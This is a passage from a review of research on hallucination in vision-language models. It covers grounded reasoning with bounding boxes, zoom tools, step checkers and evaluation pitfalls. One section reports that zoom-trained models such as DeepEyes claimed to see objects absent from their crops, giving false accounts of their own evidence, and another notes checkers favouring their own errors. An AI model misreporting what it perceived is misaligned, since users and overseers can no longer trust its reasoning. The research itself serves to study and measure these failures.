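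Training a model to depend on the image also doesn't necessarily teach it to notice when there is no image. Ahmed and colleagues tried a loss that resembles PAPO's comparison, but it didn't reduce mirages.

### Can a model hallucinate less by saying less?

Shorter descriptions tend to score better on CHAIR, so a method that shortens them may look better than it is. Although C3PO begins by deleting words, Fang and colleagues found that descriptions generally became longer after training, with more sentences and more words per image.

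This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The researchers measured the share of sentences that are false, which harmless padding also lowers. If three of ten sentences are false and the model adds two safe ones about the lighting, the share falls from 30 to 25 per cent, although three are still false. To remove the objection, the researchers would need to count the real objects that each description mentions. AMBER's Cover score does this, but they used only AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

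To evaluate contrastive decoding, Leng and colleagues had GPT-4V rate image descriptions out of 10. With the method, LLaVA-1.5's average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.2 for accuracy and from 3.5 to 3.9 for detail. The ratings cover only 24 images, but they give no sign that the descriptions became more accurate by leaving things out.

On yes-or-no questions, answering "no" more often is the equivalent of saying less. On POPE, however, contrastive decoding made LLaVA answer "yes" more often, and C3PO did the same for all five reasoning models. The results for VIC and PAPO come mostly from questions with one right answer, where a model gains nothing by not answering. But these scores don't measure whether the reasoning chains contain fewer false statements.

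Training can also make a model too cautious about what it infers. In one example from Fang and colleagues, a photograph shows a train under an overcast sky, and the question is whether there is a cloud. The original model reasons that an overcast sky means clouds and answers yes. After C3PO training, the model notes the overcast sky but concludes that it can't confirm a cloud because none has a distinct shape. The researchers present this as avoiding a hallucination, although most people would agree with the original answer.

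## Can each reasoning step be checked against the image?

Training and decoding methods can reduce how often a model makes false statements about an image, but they don't identify which statements in a particular chain of reasoning are false. Finding those requires comparing each statement with the part of the image it describes. Some developers train models to identify that part as they reason. Others let the model crop and enlarge it, or they pass the finished chain to a separate checker.

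### Reasoning chains with boxes

A grounded reasoning chain locates the things it mentions, usually with a box, which is four numbers that define a rectangle in the image. In *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built MM-GCoT, a collection of 24,022 such chains. To find the colour of the plate in the hand of the woman beside the man, one chain locates the man, then the woman, then the plate, with a box for each, and answers "white".

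The researchers started from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people had marked objects and described regions. A program matched the descriptions to the objects, linked related objects in a graph and followed paths through it, such as from a man to the woman beside him to the plate in her hand. Templates collected the bounding boxes and attributes along each path, and a language model turned them into a fluent question. People checked the 994 test questions, but only a language model checked the training examples.

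Models can also draw or check the boxes. For *Faithful-MR1* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received the image, the question and the correct answer, and marked what was needed to verify the answer. In *From Illusion to Intention* (2025), a model judges whether a box contains all the necessary evidence.

Researchers score a box by its overlap with the true one:

intersection over union = area covered by both boxes ÷ area covered by at least one

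Suppose the true box around the station clock is 100 pixels square, and the model's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the score is 8,000 ÷ 12,000, or 0.67. Wu and colleagues accept any score above 0.5. If the error were 40 pixels, the score would be 6,000 ÷ 14,000, or 0.43, and the box would fail. A box that contains the whole true box also fails if its area is at least twice as large.

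They then measure whether the answer and its box agree:

consistency = both right ÷ (both right + only the answer right + only the box right)

The score covers only the final answer and its box, not the boxes for earlier steps, because existing models rarely write grounded reasoning chains without special training. The table shows averages over three types of question for some of the models, all from early 2025 or before.

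| Model | Order | Correct answer | Correct box | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B | answer first | 70.6% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| LLaVA-13B trained on MM-GCoT | grounded chain | 76.4% | 67.1% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | answer first | 73.1% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | box first | 52.0% | 72.6% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | answer first | 74.8% | 39.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | box first | 9.6% | 75.4% | 9.7% |

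Wu and colleagues treat low consistency as a sign of hallucination and conclude that larger models are no less prone to it. But when Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to give the box before the answer, its boxes were the most accurate in the study and almost none of its answers were correct. The 3-billion-parameter version couldn't strictly follow the instructions in this order, and the 72-billion-parameter version probably had the same trouble.

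The rise in LLaVA-13B's consistency is also weak evidence that its answers depend on its boxes. Even if its answers and boxes were right independently of each other, consistency would have risen from about 12 to 56 per cent because the boxes became more accurate. The answers improved by 6 points, but the model had also been trained on similar questions, so measuring what the boxes contributed would require a version trained on the same questions without boxes.

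*GRIT* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, to write bounding boxes, using only 20 questions as training data. The reinforcement learning rewarded a correct answer, the right format and the presence of at least one box. For counting questions it also rewarded the right number of boxes, but it never rewarded correct placement. Qwen's accuracy rose from 49.5 to 72.9 per cent on spatial relations and from 40.8 to 47.8 per cent on counting, the two kinds of question it had trained on. On MathVista it gained about one point. The average overlap between its boxes and the annotated regions was between 0.33 and 0.49 on three tests.

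Boxes can accompany a false statement. In one of their examples, the trained model wrote that a picture contained six zebras and then listed seven boxes, which was the correct number. When it reviewed this reasoning, it wrote that the coordinates were accurate and covered every zebra, but it didn't mention the mismatch.

*Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) rewards the model according to how much each of its boxes overlaps the true region. This reward improved average accuracy on all six of the paper's benchmarks, with larger gains in spatial reasoning than in counting. A similar reward for marking single points brought no clear gain.

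### Returning to the image

A GRIT model gets no new pixels when it writes a box, so it can't recover a detail that the encoder missed. Other systems run a tool on the original image and give the model the result. The tool may enlarge a region or be a detector, a separate model that finds objects and draws boxes around them. Ke and colleagues count a call to such a tool as one form of reasoning step.

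In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom in on parts of an image. After each stretch of reasoning, the model either answers or writes the coordinates of a region. Software crops that region and adds it to the chain as a new image with its own visual tokens. The model can do this up to six times. If a station clock is tiny in a wide photograph, the enlarged crop may make its hands readable.

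The training rewards correct answers and adds a bonus for zooming, but only when the answer is correct. Without the bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. When it got the bonus even for wrong answers, it zoomed only a little and was less accurate.

The table shows accuracy on V* and HR-Bench, which ask about small objects in very large images. "8K" and "4K" refer to the resolution.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
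|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 71.2% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with text-only chains | 88.5% | 75.4% | 60.8% |
| DeepEyes | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |

Zheng and colleagues call zooming essential for fine detail, but their results support this only for the largest images. DeepEyes gained 18.9 points on V*, while the same training with text-only reasoning chains gained 17.3. DeepEyes also became slightly less accurate (85.9 to 84.0 per cent) on POPE's adversarial questions, which are about absent objects that would fit the scene, although it improved when the absent objects were random.

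### Does the model use the crop?

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that zoom in on images interpret the crops they receive. The researchers replaced the first crop with one that either did or didn't show the object in question, then checked what the model wrote next. All the models in the table are built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and FaithTwI is the researchers' own model.

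| Model | Claimed to see an object missing from the crop | Denied seeing an object present in the crop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| FaithTwI without data selection or the reward for not zooming | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| FaithTwI without initial fine-tuning | 96.3% | 0.0% |

DeepEyes wrote that it saw the object almost regardless of what the crop showed, but it could still answer correctly because it also had the full image. CodeV made the opposite mistake, although its training explicitly rewarded zooming in on the right region. A well-placed crop beside either model's answer is therefore little evidence that the answer came from the crop.

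DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV zoomed on more than 94 per cent of questions, but zooming raised their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it. For DeepEyes, the gain on HR-Bench 8K was only 1.4 points. DeepEyes still had a large advantage over text-only training, possibly because training with crops improved its reading of the whole image.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that DeepEyes learned to ignore its crops because it could answer many of its training questions without them. When they repeated its training, its accuracy on V* without zooming rose from 71.9 to 83.3 per cent, while the rate of false claims about its crops rose from 51.7 to 100 per cent.

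To train FaithTwI, researchers generated 13,000 questions about small objects and repeatedly selected those that the current model answered better when given the correct crop. They added a reward for answering without zooming when that was reliable. They also hid the evidence for some questions, so that the correct response was to say that the question couldn't be answered. On HR-Bench 8K, FaithTwI scored 77.3 per cent with zooming and 71.5 per cent without, so its crops contribute to its accuracy. A version built on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, reached 84.5 per cent.

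The results only modestly support the explanation based on easy questions. Removing both the selection of questions and the reward for not zooming raised the rate of false claims about crops from 2.2 to 7.4 per cent, while removing the initial fine-tuning raised it to 96.3 per cent. That fine-tuning used only 1,000 examples, but some showed the model how to recover after a crop that missed the object, and these direct demonstrations seem to matter most.

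Image regions can also help when the model doesn't choose them during a long reasoning chain. *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) separates finding the relevant region from reasoning about it. On V*, the trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 93.2 per cent with its own boxes and 93.7 per cent with the true ones. Random boxes lowered accuracy, which shows that the boxes influence the answers.

### Separate checkers

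A checker can work on any written reasoning chain, even one without bounding boxes. It splits the chain into claims, tests each one against the image and sends back those that fail to be rewritten. The model that wrote the chain can also check it, or a second model or a detector can.

*VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models check each reasoning step against the image. They collected 1,645 answers with short reasoning chains from seven models, and three trained annotators marked each of the 5,604 steps as right or wrong and explained the errors. Of the 1,143 chains that ended in a correct answer, 179 (about one in six) contained an error.

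The critique score in the table combines three F1 scores, for spotting wrong answers, spotting wrong steps and explaining what is wrong with them. Net correction is the share of wrong answers that the model corrected minus the share of right answers that it made wrong. The models all date from 2024, so the table is now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Critique score | Net correction, own critique | Net correction, human critique |
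|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 28.8 | 76.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.3 | 25.6 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 24.9 | 78.0 |
| InternVL2-76B | 26.4 | 11.7 | 72.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 21.8 | −8.7 | 40.3 |
| Trained people | 86.5 | n/a | n/a |

VISCO concludes that the bottleneck is finding errors, not fixing them. That is probably right, but human critiques make fixing very easy. A note that the clock reads 3:40, not 3:20, gives the model the fact it got wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the model can correct its answer once it learns that the answer is wrong.

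Models accepted too many false steps, and they were worse at judging perception than reasoning. GPT-4o scored 46.8 on perception tasks and 55.7 on reasoning tasks, while people scored slightly higher on perception than on reasoning. When the researchers inserted a false sentence into a correct chain, models often rejected later sentences that didn't depend on it.

Their remedy, LookBack, breaks each step into small questions. The statement that a toilet is directly behind a cat and the cat isn't turning away becomes "Is the toilet directly behind the cat?" and "Is the cat turning away from the toilet?" The model answers these from the image before judging the step. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's critique score from 45.0 to 55.5 and its net correction from 24.9 to 36.4. GPT-4o's critique score rose by 5.5 points.

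Developers have since trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution. A common test is VisualProcessBench, which has 2,866 solutions and 26,950 human labels, according to *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026). *Athena* (2025) reports that most general open models with about 7 billion parameters did no better than random guessing on this test. Athena's 7-billion-parameter process reward model beat the commercial models it was compared with.

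Most problems in VisualProcessBench are mathematical, so a checker could score well by catching bad algebra. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) therefore adds a test of perception alone, with 1,000 true descriptions of puzzles and 1,000 in which GPT-4.1 changed one detail. These planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, because a model's own misreadings often match what another model would predict.

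*Grounding the Score* (2026) uses one checker to separate errors in reading the image from errors in reasoning. The checker lists the visual premises of each step and compares them with a structured description extracted from the image. It then adjusts the step's score based on this comparison, so that sound algebra based on a misread label doesn't get full credit.

### Shared blind spots

A checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for this problem on medical image questions. Each checker judged wrong answers from six models without knowing which model produced them. Checkers were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

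Suppose a model misreads 10 details in 100. A checker that misses 30 per cent of these errors leaves three, while one that misses 80 per cent leaves eight. Using a different model as the checker should help, but only if it fails on different images. The five commercial models that miscounted the legs of altered animals mostly made the same mistake, so any one of them would have been a poor checker for the others.

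Stronger models may also be harder to check. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that a strong model's errors tend to be subtle, so even a checker whose weaknesses are unrelated to the model's catches fewer of them.

The wording of the check can introduce errors. *SAGE* (2026) describes a photograph of a hospital whose sign clearly reads "Moorgreen Hospital". When a model was asked whether a sign identified the building as Stobhill Hospital, it gave "yes" a probability of 98.6 per cent. Asking the model what name is on the sign, then comparing its answer with the claim, would at least avoid suggesting the wrong name.

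### The sculpture and the chair

A checker that perceives the image perfectly can still approve a wrong conclusion, as Ke and colleagues' example of the sculpture mistaken for a chair shows. The table applies two possible checks to that reasoning chain.

| Step in the chain | Check of the stated visual facts | Check that also looks for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The object has four legs. | True, and the box is correct | True |
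| It has a backrest. | True, and the box is correct | True |
| Anything with four legs and a backrest is a chair. | Skipped, because it isn't about this image | False, since a sculpture could have both. Is there a plinth or a label? |
| The object is a chair. | Accepted, because it follows | Rejected, because the object stands on a plinth with the artist's name |

The check of stated facts misses the error because every visual statement in the chain is true. Adding the question "Is this a chair?" might not help, since the object looks like one. The other check works because it looks for evidence the chain never mentioned. It succeeds only if the checker thinks of sculptures as an exception and the photograph shows the plinth, which a tight crop around the legs and backrest would cut out.

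*BLINK-Twice* (2025) tests models on images in which one thing looks like another. Its reference chains include a step that identifies the misleading appearance and another that lists the visual clues to what the object really is. Checking for those steps comes closer to what the sculpture example requires than checking bounding boxes does.

Rules inferred from examples cause a similar problem. Suppose six shapes, none of them round, go into the box from the earlier puzzle and come out blue. A chain may describe all six correctly and infer that the box paints only shapes with straight sides. Each observation passes the check and the rule fits all six examples, but the box may paint every shape. A program can test whether a rule fits the examples, but only a further example, such as a circle, can decide between two rules that both fit. *MM-CoT* (2025) tests visual consistency and logical coherence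 separately, but this chain could pass both tests.

### The cost of checking and the case for people

Checking every claim takes a lot of computation. A method like LookBack makes one request per step to extract the claims, one per claim to test it and one per step for the verdict, so a chain of ten steps with three claims each needs roughly 50 requests. *Grounding the Score* reduces the work by extracting the evidence from the image only once, but a checker can't use that description to test details missing from it. Zooming can also lengthen the reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepEyes wrote an average of 754 tokens per response, compared with 314 for its base model.

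A checker can also do harm by rejecting true claims. If it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them and its errors are independent, 87 per cent of chains with 40 true claims will have at least one rejected. Rewriting those claims can spoil a correct answer, as LLaVA-v1.6-7B's negative score on VISCO shows. Correcting false claims doesn't necessarily improve the answer either. Uppaal and colleagues report that rewriting false sentences made chains more truthful, but they claim only that it preserved the accuracy of the answers.

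People are slower than models but were much better checkers in VISCO, especially of perception. They can still be wrong, and the three annotators' initial agreement on whether steps were correct was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They met after every 50 examples to resolve disagreements. For BLINK-Twice, five annotators spent 60 hours reviewing reasoning chains GPT-4o had drafted, and checking the altered images and their questions took about 50 more hours.

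Nobody can review every chain this way. Human review makes most sense where a mistake would be serious, as in a medical diagnosis, and for the few visual statements that the answer depends on. Boxes can make this faster by showing the reviewer where to look first. But the reviewer also needs the whole image, and should look at it before seeing the model's description, because the description might suggest what to find.
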